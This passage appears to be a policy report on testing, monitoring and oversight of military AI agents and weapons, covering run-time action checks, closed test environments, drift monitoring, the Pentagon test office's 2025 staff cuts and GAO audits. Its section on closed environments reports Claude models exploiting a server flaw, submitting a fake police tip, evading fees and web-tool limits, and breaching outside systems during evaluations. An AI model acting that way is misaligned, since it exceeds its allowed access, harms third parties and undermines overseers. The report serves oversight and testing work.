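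Some actions are dangerous enough to block outright. A separate program can check each action before the agent executes it, much as a run-time monitor checks a learned pilot's commands. For the agent that moved the screening unit, the rule could be that nobody may reassign a unit supporting the main attack during the attack's last six hours without an officer's authorisation. Engineers can verify this rule before deployment, and the program then only has to compare each action with it. But they can't write "follow the commander's intent" as a rule that the program can check. The rule about reassigning units would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't prevent an equally foolish one that nobody had thought of.

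Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies. They run the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record the steps as well as the result. They should report each task separately, because commanders can plan around a task the agent always fails only if they know which one it is. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs across ten tasks might succeed nine times out of ten at each of them, or always succeed at nine and always fail at the tenth.

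This measurement also shows which improvements are real. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A buyer who saw one good demonstration of such a design could easily mistake luck for better coordination.

When an agent's behaviour changes, testers can look for the cause by editing one item in its memory and rerunning the task with everything else unchanged. For a group of agents, they can insert an error into a message and trace it from one agent to the next. They can draw these errors from a catalogue of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. If someone adds an agent to the group, testers have to retest the whole group, because testing the new agent alone reveals little about how the others will respond to it.

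### Why agents are tested in closed environments

Testers have to let agents act to collect this evidence, and an agent under test can act on something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

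Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and that the form was an invented tip to a police department. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. The report therefore shows that agents do such things, but not how often.

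Similar behaviour would be more serious in a headquarters. An agent without access to an intelligence database might use a token it found in another program. An agent that fills in forms might order fuel or request a satellite pass. If it did so during a test on a live network, people might act on the request. Testers therefore use closed environments with imitation databases and fictional units.

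The test network's own controls have to keep an AI agent inside, and someone has to check them before the test starts, because telling the agent that it is in a closed environment does not isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but that search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

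After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but the company already knew about those cases.

Closing the environment makes tests less realistic. Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access in some evaluations to grade it on real tasks. An imitation internet contains only what its builders put there. If they never built a page that charges a fee, testers won't learn that the agent tries to avoid paying. Replaying recorded responses from real systems is more realistic, but it fails when the agent makes a request that has no recorded response.

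The agent may also behave differently if it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain its behaviour in that case. One edited transcript can't establish how much such beliefs matter in general, and the models tested ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released versions.

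A military test team could give the agent live information but send its orders to a dummy system. This protects real units, but events in the live feed soon diverge from the agent's orders. If the agent orders a convoy north and the feed shows it still driving south, the agent may infer that the convoy disobeyed. To test long operations, the team needs a simulation that responds to the agent's decisions. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon has a separate project, Ender's Foundry, for faster AI-enabled simulation and testing. Testers would still have to show that its simulated wars resemble real ones closely enough to support their claims.

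### Monitoring and re-approval after fielding

No closed test can reproduce the memory an agent builds up over months of real operations. Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence can come only from operational use, and that the decision to field an agent has to be kept under review.

Staged release limits the harm while that evidence accumulates. At first, one headquarters might run the agent alongside its staff and compare their proposals without acting on the agent's. Officers could then approve its proposals for routine supply moves, and other headquarters could follow if the results were good. Each stage needs conditions for going back as well as forward. Otherwise, a command that has reassigned its planners may keep using a bad agent because it no longer has an alternative.

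Monitors need a baseline to detect drift in an agent's behaviour. Suppose that before fielding, the agent recommended the same main plan in 70 out of 100 runs of a standard exercise. Monitors later repeat the runs with a copy of the agent's current memory. Chance could easily explain a fall to 62, but it is an unlikely explanation for a fall to 50, which someone should investigate. The standard tools for monitoring AI mostly detect changes in the incoming data, so they would not detect a change in the agent's behaviour when the data stayed the same.

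A monitor that compares each week only with the week before would raise no alarm if the figure fell by one point a week, even though it would drop from 70 to 50 in 20 weeks. The study therefore recommends keeping a fixed reference as well. One way is to keep an unchanged copy of the agent that officials approved, occasionally give it a sample of the live agent's inputs, and compare what the two do. A difference is not necessarily a fault, because the live agent may have learned something useful. Nobody has yet established how large a change should trigger a new test or a return to the earlier version, which the study treats as a main unsolved problem.

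Correcting an agent is harder than correcting a database. If an analyst withdraws a report that a bridge is down, the agent may delete the report but keep a route plan based on it, and two subagents may hold summaries of that plan. The correction has to reach the plan and both summaries before anyone uses them to route a convoy. Testers can plant a false report, withdraw it and time how long its effects last.

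Evidence about an agent should also have an expiry date. An approval might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the agent gains a new tool, joins an ally's system or drifts beyond an agreed limit. Nuclear plants already undergo periodic safety reviews, and American medical regulators can approve a plan in advance that lets a manufacturer make certain changes without a new application. An armed force could likewise authorise routine updates to an agent's maps in advance and require a new review before the agent takes on targeting.

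Some uncertainty will remain, and Richard and colleagues want a named official to be responsible for it. For example, if nobody knows how an agent behaves with more than 60 days of memory, that official should have access to the logs and the power to clear the memory or switch the agent off. The vendor often can't do this job, since it may be unable to see how its model behaves on a secret network. Without a named official, the risk falls on the watch officer, who has the least time to investigate it and may not know that it exists.

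## Who checks the testers

The armed services run the operational tests of the systems they want to buy, and their own agencies make the first assessment of the results. When a system contains AI, two Pentagon offices outside the services are supposed to help check that work. The operational test office reviews test plans and results, and a small Responsible AI Division helps programmes follow the Pentagon's principles for AI. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined both offices in 2026 and found them short of staff.

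### What the operational test office can do

The Director of the Pentagon's operational test office is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the Director give opinions directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's consent. The Director can also send observers to any operational test and see any Pentagon record that the job requires, including the evidence that a simulation is valid. This right applies only to records the Pentagon holds, so it does not cover training data that a company keeps on its own servers.

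The Director has the most power over a major programme while its test is being planned. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code forbids operational testing until the Director has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding. If a service proposes to fire a new missile twice in clear weather, the Director can refuse the plan. The Director also decides how many copies of the system the service must buy for testing.

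After the test, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defence committees must receive the same report as the Secretary, who may attach comments but can't soften the text. Until the committees have the report, the programme normally has to stay in low-rate production.

By 31 January each year, the Director must also send Congress a report listing any departures from approved test plans. The services may comment on a draft, but they can't delay it by not responding. If the report is classified, the Director must submit an unclassified version at the same time. In late 2022, Congress extended that duty to reports marked "controlled unclassified", a label for information that is sensitive but not secret.

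### What it can't do

The office has no veto over production. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* says that no weapon can enter full production without the office's "signoff", but the law requires only a report. Once the Secretary and the committees had the report, the Secretary could order 10,000 drones that the office had found ineffective, though Congress could refuse to fund them. Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun because he accepted the office's verdict, but he was free to ignore it.

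The Director also cannot keep an untested weapon from troops. If the Pentagon decides to use a major system before the production decision, the Director has to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The Director's office can only advise on developmental tests, and it depends on the services to carry out operational tests.

The Director's strongest powers cover major programmes, a legal category based largely on cost. The Director may designate a smaller programme as major for these purposes, which makes it subject to the same plan approval and report, but the statute does not require this. A cheap autonomous drone may therefore get no outside review unless the Director chooses to examine it and has staff available to do so.

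### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, kept only one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The law protects the Director's independence and requires the President to explain a dismissal to Congress, but it did not stop the Secretary from removing most of the staff while leaving the Director in place.

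Press reports disagreed about the size of the cut because they counted different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* explains that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. CBS News put the civilian workforce at 118. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* started from 94 employees and included 15 military staff in the number remaining.

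| Count | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO's audit | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them, from Breaking Defense | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian employees, from CBS News | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Employees, from Defense One | 94 | 45, including 15 military | 52% |

The figures of 126 and 106 are consistent with each other, while those of 118 and 94 may come from different dates or leave out different groups. The cut in Defense One's figures looks smallest mainly because its later figure includes military staff, without whom the cut would be 68%.

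The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit published on 30 June, lists 45 authorised civilian posts for January 2026. The original order's total was also 45, but that comprised 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Some areas recovered more than others. Cyber assessment had ten posts before the cut, five just after it and nine in January. Space and strategic warfare went from 14 to three and then nine, and land warfare from 19 to four and then five. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, so it probably omits some of the 126.

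### What the auditors found

The office follows the testing of programmes on its oversight list, which had between 237 and 266 entries from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The list shrank from 265 entries in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 entries remained after the removals, though Breaking Defense describes 173 as the number before them. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it used lists from other dates.

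Some of the reduction had nothing to do with staffing. The reasons for removing programmes included cancellation, merger and a decision that oversight was no longer needed. Only the last necessarily means that the office stopped overseeing a programme it could still have overseen, and there is no public breakdown of removals by reason.

Each person had more work even with the shorter list of programmes. Before the cut, the office had 2.5 programmes for every filled civilian post. With 173 programmes, the ratio was 5.8 for 30 posts and 3.8 for 45. These ratios are crude because some employees are administrators. They probably understate the change, since contractors had done much of the analysis.

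The action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy. An officer without that background could still check that a drone's test plan includes jamming, but might not notice that the test jammer is far weaker than the enemy's.

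Ending the contracts also limited the staff's access to evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, had supplied analysts and managed the central store of raw test data. According to GAO, the work stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which even fully cleared staff need to read classified results, and this made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

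The loss of senior posts is less visible. The deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, whose members rank roughly with generals and admirals. The Office of Senator Warren quotes GAO's finding that their rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The deputies had also provided continuity when administrations changed. It is harder for a mid-level official to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate, even under the same statute.

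GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but it criticised the effect on capacity. Much of that criticism rests on interviews with officers who had lost colleagues and had a stake in the answer. They warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This is a prediction, and auditors would find it hard to count such faults because nobody would have recorded them. The figures for posts and programmes don't depend on the officers' opinions, and they also support GAO's criticism.

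### Avoiding the test through the middle tier

The officers also feared that the services could use the middle tier, the faster pathway for prototypes and nearly finished products, to avoid operational and live-fire testing. Programmes on that pathway are not legally major defence acquisition programmes, even when they are expensive, so the requirements for an approved plan and a report before full production don't automatically apply to them.

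Suppose a service wants an armed drone boat. On the major capability pathway, it would need the Director's approval of the operational test and a report before buying the boat in quantity. On the middle tier, it could spend up to five years on a prototype and up to five more on fielding, relying on its own demonstrations throughout. By then it might own hundreds of boats, and an unfavourable report would come too late to influence the purchase, though crews could still learn from it what to avoid.

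Congress had tried to deal with this in fiscal 2024 by giving the office $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the middle tier. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, or about 14%.

Many of the other 95 programmes may be small or far from fielding, so they cannot all be assumed to be cases of evasion. The officers said the services could choose the middle tier to escape a hard test, but did not say how many times they had. The low coverage makes this difficult to find out, because an action officer assigned to the programme would be best placed to notice, and most of these programmes have none.

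Autonomous systems have a partial safeguard. Directive 3000.09 and the operational test office's manual on AI apply on every pathway, so they still bind a service whose programme is not on the list. But the service then judges its own compliance.

### Redundancy and savings

In his memorandum, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. In a speech that November, he defended the wider policy as accepting more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce the risk in fighting.

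A former senior defence official gave Defense One the best argument for the cuts. The official noted that the services already run the tests and write their own evaluations, so a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe. A change to testing standards would be more worrying, but the order did not appear to make one.

Some duplication of work is unavoidable if Congress wants a second opinion from someone who isn't buying the weapon. In 1985, the Army and the operational test office judged the Sergeant York on the same trials and by the same standards, but the Army reached a much more favourable verdict.

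The promised saving of $300 million a year is plausible as a budget figure, but it would remove nearly 80% of the office's spending, which CBS News found was about $377 million a year. Salaries can explain only a small part of the saving, because the 96 abolished posts would otherwise have to cost over $3 million each. Most of the money must come from contracts and other spending, including the analysis that helped a small staff follow more than 200 programmes. The figure also leaves out the cost of any bad weapon that the office would have caught. When Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, the Army had yet to spend about $2.2 billion of the planned $4 billion, which is more than seven years of the promised savings even before inflation. One old case can't establish that the office pays for itself every year, but it shows that the office would need to catch few such weapons to cover its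 costs.

Robert Behler, who ran the office in President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could carry out its legal duties, especially producing the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy".

The Pentagon has been slow to explain its reasoning. In August 2025 it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review. By May 2026, according to the Warren letter, the Pentagon had still not given Congress a justification or the analysis of the effects that Congress had ordered. In June, more than a year after losing the staff, the office was studying its own workload.

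### The annual reports disappear from view

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO. On 17 August POGO could still open the files at their old addresses on the same website, and it then published its own copies. A foreign intelligence service could have saved the reports before the links were removed, so removing them mostly inconvenienced journalists, researchers and voters.

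A more reasonable version of the security argument is that harmless facts can become sensitive when someone combines many of them. For example, ten years of reports might show that a radar keeps failing in the same conditions. This risk might justify leaving more detail out of future reports, but it is a weak reason to hide old ones that anyone may already have copied.

POGO says the removal appears to break federal law. The statute that governs the office requires an unclassified report to Congress but does not mention a website. POGO's case therefore depends more on a separate law, which requires the Pentagon to make public the reports it must send to Congress.

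Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had demanded an explanation. In a letter of 12 August, they urged Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts, and asked him to answer 26 numbered questions by 26 August. They asked who had helped choose the programmes to drop, whether military services or defence companies had taken part, and how the office would measure its performance if automation and AI took over some staff duties.

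### What Congress has changed

Congress first responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties. It also authorises contracts with federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, to plan tests and analyse data, and requires the Secretary to ensure the Director can pay for them. The Director also gained access to the services' approved test plans and strategies for independent review.

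The act does not specify how many staff are enough. The Secretary can argue that 45 posts are sufficient for 173 programmes, while Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit proves the opposite. A minimum number of staff or a required share of middle-tier programmes would be easier to enforce, although a fixed number could become unsuitable as programmes change.

Another part of the same act may have the opposite effect. It requires the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defence acquisition system. A Director could comply by planning tests earlier, so that they delay fewer programmes. But a Secretary who wants to move quickly might cite the requirement against a Director who asks for another month of trials. The Director would have a good counterargument, because the statute still guarantees independence from acquisition officials.

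GAO also suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, whether the Director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the office needs more secure workspace and a government-run store of test data. The store would prevent another loss of access to the data when a contract ends.

The House bill for fiscal 2027 covers part of this. Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, lists a section on "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation", the posts that the reorganisation removed from the senior ranks. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee would create regional test hubs and a central repository of test assets. The repository would cover facilities that programmes could use for testing, so it would not meet GAO's concern about test data. More ranges would help programmes that are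 waiting for a place to test, but would not add anyone to review their plans.

### Responsible AI, on paper and in practice

The operational test office judges whether a system works in combat. The Pentagon's policy on "Responsible AI" covers how programmes design, buy, use and monitor AI. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, published 14 October 2026) traces the policy from ethical principles adopted in 2020 to a 2021 memorandum with six tenets and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. The plan leaves most of this work to the services and agencies that build the systems. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

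The tenets guide programmes but don't bind them as a formal instruction would. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described them as a memo that the Pentagon had signalled people should implement. A programme can ignore them without failing a test, and the Responsible AI Division lacks the Director's power to refuse a plan.

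A 2023 memorandum authorized ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. In February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The division was part of the Pentagon's AI office, which has since been renamed. That office reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The move put the people who promote safeguards under an official whose main job is developing technology. The Pentagon's test director held a similar position in the hierarchy before 1983.

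A council meant to help the services share information about Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile, officials in four parts of the Pentagon had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out what others did while it was building its own oversight structure. The council now meets again but has no charter, so other priorities could easily interrupt it again.

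The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which now means using models free from a vendor's usage limits where those might restrict lawful military action. This definition addresses who decides how to use a model, which was the subject of the dispute with Anthropic, but not whether the model is reliable. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

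### What ten projects can show

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025: the five armed services under the department, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. An official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
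| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

Every military system has some risk in use, so the six teams that had identified risks had at least looked for them, and they are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The four teams that had found none may have had safe or early-stage projects, or may not have looked very hard.

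The answers about requirements are more troubling, because testers work from requirements. If the requirements don't include operators being able to tell when a recogniser is outside its limits, a test plan can cover every requirement without checking this. The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have been working on immature projects, and Czyz noted that some were at an early stage. But monitoring is easiest to include early, and AI agents need it most because their memory can change how they behave.

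Some obstacles were practical ones that even a well-meaning team could not overcome by itself. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

GAO warned that its findings can't be generalised to the whole Pentagon. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378. Ten perfect answers would have shown only that at least 74% of projects were in order.

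The sample was not random, so even those wide ranges don't strictly apply. Taking one project from each organisation gives Cyber Command as much weight as the Army. Well-run projects may have been easier to survey, which would make the Pentagon look better than it is. Too many early projects would make it look worse. The officials also described their own work, mostly before the January 2026 strategy.

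Ten cases can still disprove a universal claim. If the Pentagon said that every AI project had requirements in line with its tenets, four counterexamples would refute it, regardless of how GAO had found them. The ten cases also show what to examine next. A larger audit could draw projects at random from the list of 378, ask to see each monitoring plan instead of asking whether one exists, and report weapons separately from office software. With 100 projects and the same 30% share of uncertain answers, the range would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

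GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

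## How much time testing and approval take

When Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the operational test office in 2025, he said the change would get weapons to troops faster. The time saved depends on how much of a programme's schedule is spent on tests and approvals. A smaller test office does not shorten the time spent on budgets, contracts, development and repairs.

### Eleven or twelve years to a first capability

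GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. For the 75 that legally count as major programmes, GAO looked at the time from programme start to initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. The expected average for another 17 was 149 months. The other 15 had no date or a classified one.

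GAO's headline average is just over 12 years, which matches the forecast for the 17 unfinished programmes. The average for all 60 programmes with known dates is about 11.4 years. The forecast is probably too low, because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them after long delays. GAO also doubts the delivery dates of eight others, which had postponed earlier steps such as operational testing. In a separate audit in December 2025, GAO noted that the average had been ten years in 2019, just before the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing rules to emphasise speed. The new rules may not have caused the increase, because the mix of programmes changes from year to year.

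These averages don't show how the programmes spent the time. The reasons programmes gave GAO for their delays included immature technology, software faults and poor test results. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and went into full production within five years. By contrast, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, after 13 years of development and more than $7 billion.

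Slow development can also leave less time for testing, so even a 12-year programme can test too little. If a prototype arrives six months late and the delivery date stays the same, the testers lose six months.

### Waiting for a test and repairing what it found

Testing can delay a programme because the system has to wait for a test, or because a test reveals a fault that engineers must fix. *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a set of case studies by DOT&E, the operational test office, describes both kinds of delay in the Army's THAAD missile interceptor. In early flight tests the interceptor missed six times in a row, each time for a different reason, and flight testing later stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. After testing resumed, the Missile Defense Agency could not produce target missiles fast enough. Two targets failed, so no flight tests took place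 in 2008 or 2009.

The testing process caused the wait for targets, but not the five-year redesign. Troops would have had the same interceptor sooner without the wait. The redesign was needed because of faults already in the missile, and skipping it would have given troops an interceptor that missed. The tests only determined when the Army learned of those faults. Time spent running a test also counts as delay caused by testing, since a system that needed no test would not need that time.

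The two overlap somewhat, because a badly designed process can also cause unnecessary repairs. Even a very reliable system can fail a strict test by chance, and its engineers might then spend months looking for a fault that hardly matters. Testing too late also makes repairs slower. Developmental tests of Spider, a remotely controlled munition that replaces landmines, concentrated on its technical requirements and did little to check whether soldiers could operate it. Operational tests from 2005 onwards showed that they could not. The Army improved the software and the training, but Spider did not pass as both effective and suitable until November 2012. Full production began seven years late, partly because testing with soldiers came too late.

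In its December 2025 audit, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices drawn from leading companies: involving testers in early decisions, testing in repeated cycles, giving testers detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

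GAO compared documents, so it could not calculate how many months early testing would save. Its explanation of the delays is still persuasive. Programmes often start with optimistic assumptions about how the system will do in tests, and GAO says testing reveals when those assumptions were wrong.

### Why programmes slipped

In 2011 the Pentagon examined 40 programmes with significant delays. Ashton Carter, its top weapons buyer, and Michael Gilmore, its top tester, signed a joint memo on the results. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), problems found in testing had delayed 37 of the 40, and these delays were much longer than those caused by testing itself. ExecutiveGov reported that testing had delayed only seven programmes and was not the main cause of delay in any of them. Carter's signature makes the finding more credible because, as a buyer, he had less reason than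 Gilmore to defend the testers.

The test office (DOT&E) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). It selected 115 of the 320 programmes on its oversight list, choosing those that had slipped by about six months or more and had a full production decision after 2000. The delays lasted up to 15 years. Analysts wrote a case study of each programme and recorded every cause that applied, so the counts for each cause add up to more than 115.

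| Cause of delay | Programmes | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational tests | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble conducting the test | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programmes that had trouble conducting a test also had at least one other cause of delay. Better ranges and more targets might have shortened those delays, but they would not have removed every cause of delay in any of the 115 cases.

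The Navy had the most trouble conducting tests, with 16 of its 43 programmes (37%) affected, compared with 14% of other programmes. Its testers often had to wait for a ship, the system itself or a realistic target. The problem persists. GAO's *Navy Vessel Testing* found that the Navy had not developed or sustained the physical and digital assets it needs to improve operational testing.

The 2014 figures measure less than people often use them to show. They count causes, so a two-month wait for a target and a five-year redesign carry the same weight. They also measure delays against a programme's own plan, so a programme that schedules two years of tests and finishes them on time has no delay. None of the categories covers waiting for a signature on a test plan or for an authority to operate, so analysts would have had to record such a wait under scheduling or management, or leave it out.

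Troops sometimes have a weapon even when its full-production decision is late. The 2018 update from the test office (DOT&E) lists the Patriot PAC-3 air-defence system as at least 17 years late for full production, because it missed key requirements in a 2002 operational test. The Army still bought missiles every two years and used the system in Iraq in 2003, where Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, DOT&E recorded a delay of more than seven years that did not affect deliveries.

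The test office was also assessing an accusation against itself. Inside Defense observed in 2014 that the briefing could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. GAO had no such stake, but its *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) came to a similar view, concluding that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and only limited cost increases and delays.

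There is therefore good evidence that testing rarely caused the worst delays in conventional weapons. The evidence is weaker for AI because these studies predate the current generation of learned systems. They also predate the 2025 staff cuts, which may have slowed the office's review of plans.

### What holds up AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were at the Pentagon: a chatbot, targeting software for an infantry vehicle, the Army's shared AI infrastructure and the Maven targeting programme. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements, interviewed the officials in charge and grouped the most common complaints into six areas: a shortage of experts, rights to data, slow contracts, vague requirements, testing and price.

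The most specific complaint about time came from leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who said that an ordinary federal contract could take two years to award, partly because internal approval can take up to a year. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. Officials at Project Linchpin, the Army's AI infrastructure programme, said that the traditional plan of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI.

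Officials also struggled with testing, mainly because they didn't know which methods to use or how to keep checking a model whose performance might decline. This can lengthen a programme, but differently from waiting for a test range. Price can also stop a purchase. One company wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for the infantry vehicle's targeting software, which would have cost the Army more than $500 million a year. The Army refused and began looking for a cheaper licence.

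Some attempts to save time on paperwork left agencies with less power to demand a working product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed software to help communities plan for disasters and could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one whose terms did not let it require further testing after the award. The Pentagon started Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted to move quickly, and officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

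GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't represent federal AI buying as a whole, and the two-year figure comes from a civilian department. The auditors recorded what officials found difficult but did not time each step. Their findings make contracts a plausible main cause of delay, but they did not measure how much of the delay contracts cause.

### One drone on two schedules

This example uses illustrative durations to show how the steps combine. An army wants a small armed drone with the truck recogniser. The drone's operator approves every target, so it needs no senior review. Developmental tests reveal a fault that takes five months to repair, and the operational test can't begin without an authority to operate. The last two columns give the months when each step starts and ends, counted from the start of the programme.

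| Step | Length in months | One step at a time | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement and test plan | 4 | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Get the money and award the contract | 12 | 4–16 | 4–16 |
| Build the drone and train the software | 10 | 16–26 | 16–26 |
| Get approval to fly | 3 | 26–29 | 23–26 |
| Run developmental tests | 4 | 29–33 | 26–30 |
| Repair the fault | 5 | 33–38 | 30–35 |
| Get an authority to operate | 6 | 38–44 | 26–32 |
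| Wait for a range | 3 | 44–47 | 32–35 |
| Run the operational test | 2 | 47–49 | 35–37 |
| Report and decide on fielding | 2 | 49–51 | 37–39 |

If the steps are done one at a time, the drone takes 51 months. Approvals, the wait for a test range and the final decision take 14 months, the tests take six and the repair takes five. The requirement, the contract and the build take the remaining 26.

Overlapping the steps saves 12 months without dropping any tests. Airworthiness officials assess the design during the last three months of the build. Security staff start work when the developmental tests start, and the team books the range while engineers are still repairing the fault. The tests and the final decision now take eight of the 39 months. Abolishing them would save only seven months, because the drone would still wait until month 32 for its authority to operate. Nobody would have found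 the fault by then, so crews would discover it in combat.

Awarding the contract is the longest step, at 12 months. If the army could do it in 45 days, as the Pentagon's AI office has done with one flexible type of contract, the drone would be ready after about 28 months. That would save more time than abolishing both the tests and the final decision.

Speeding up the authority to operate would save no time here, because it takes six months and the tests and repair that run alongside it take nine. If it took 12 months, it would delay the operational test by three months and raise the total to 42. A programme manager who wants to save time therefore has to know which step is holding up the others. That step can change as the programme improves. If earlier testing cut the repair from five months to two, the drone would be ready after 36 months. The tests and repair would then take as long as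 the authority to operate, and the army would have to shorten both to save more time.

Overlapping approval with development has its own risks. Security officials in this example approve the drone in month 32, but engineers keep changing its software until month 35. If a change affects anything the officials checked, they may have to check it again. The airworthiness officials take a similar risk by assessing a design before the builders finish it.

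The result also depends heavily on how long each step takes. If the army already had a requirement and a contract, the step-by-step schedule would fall to 35 months, and tests and approvals would take 20 of them, or 57%. The claim that testing causes little of the delay is therefore much more convincing for a new weapon than for an update.

### When approval outlasts the model

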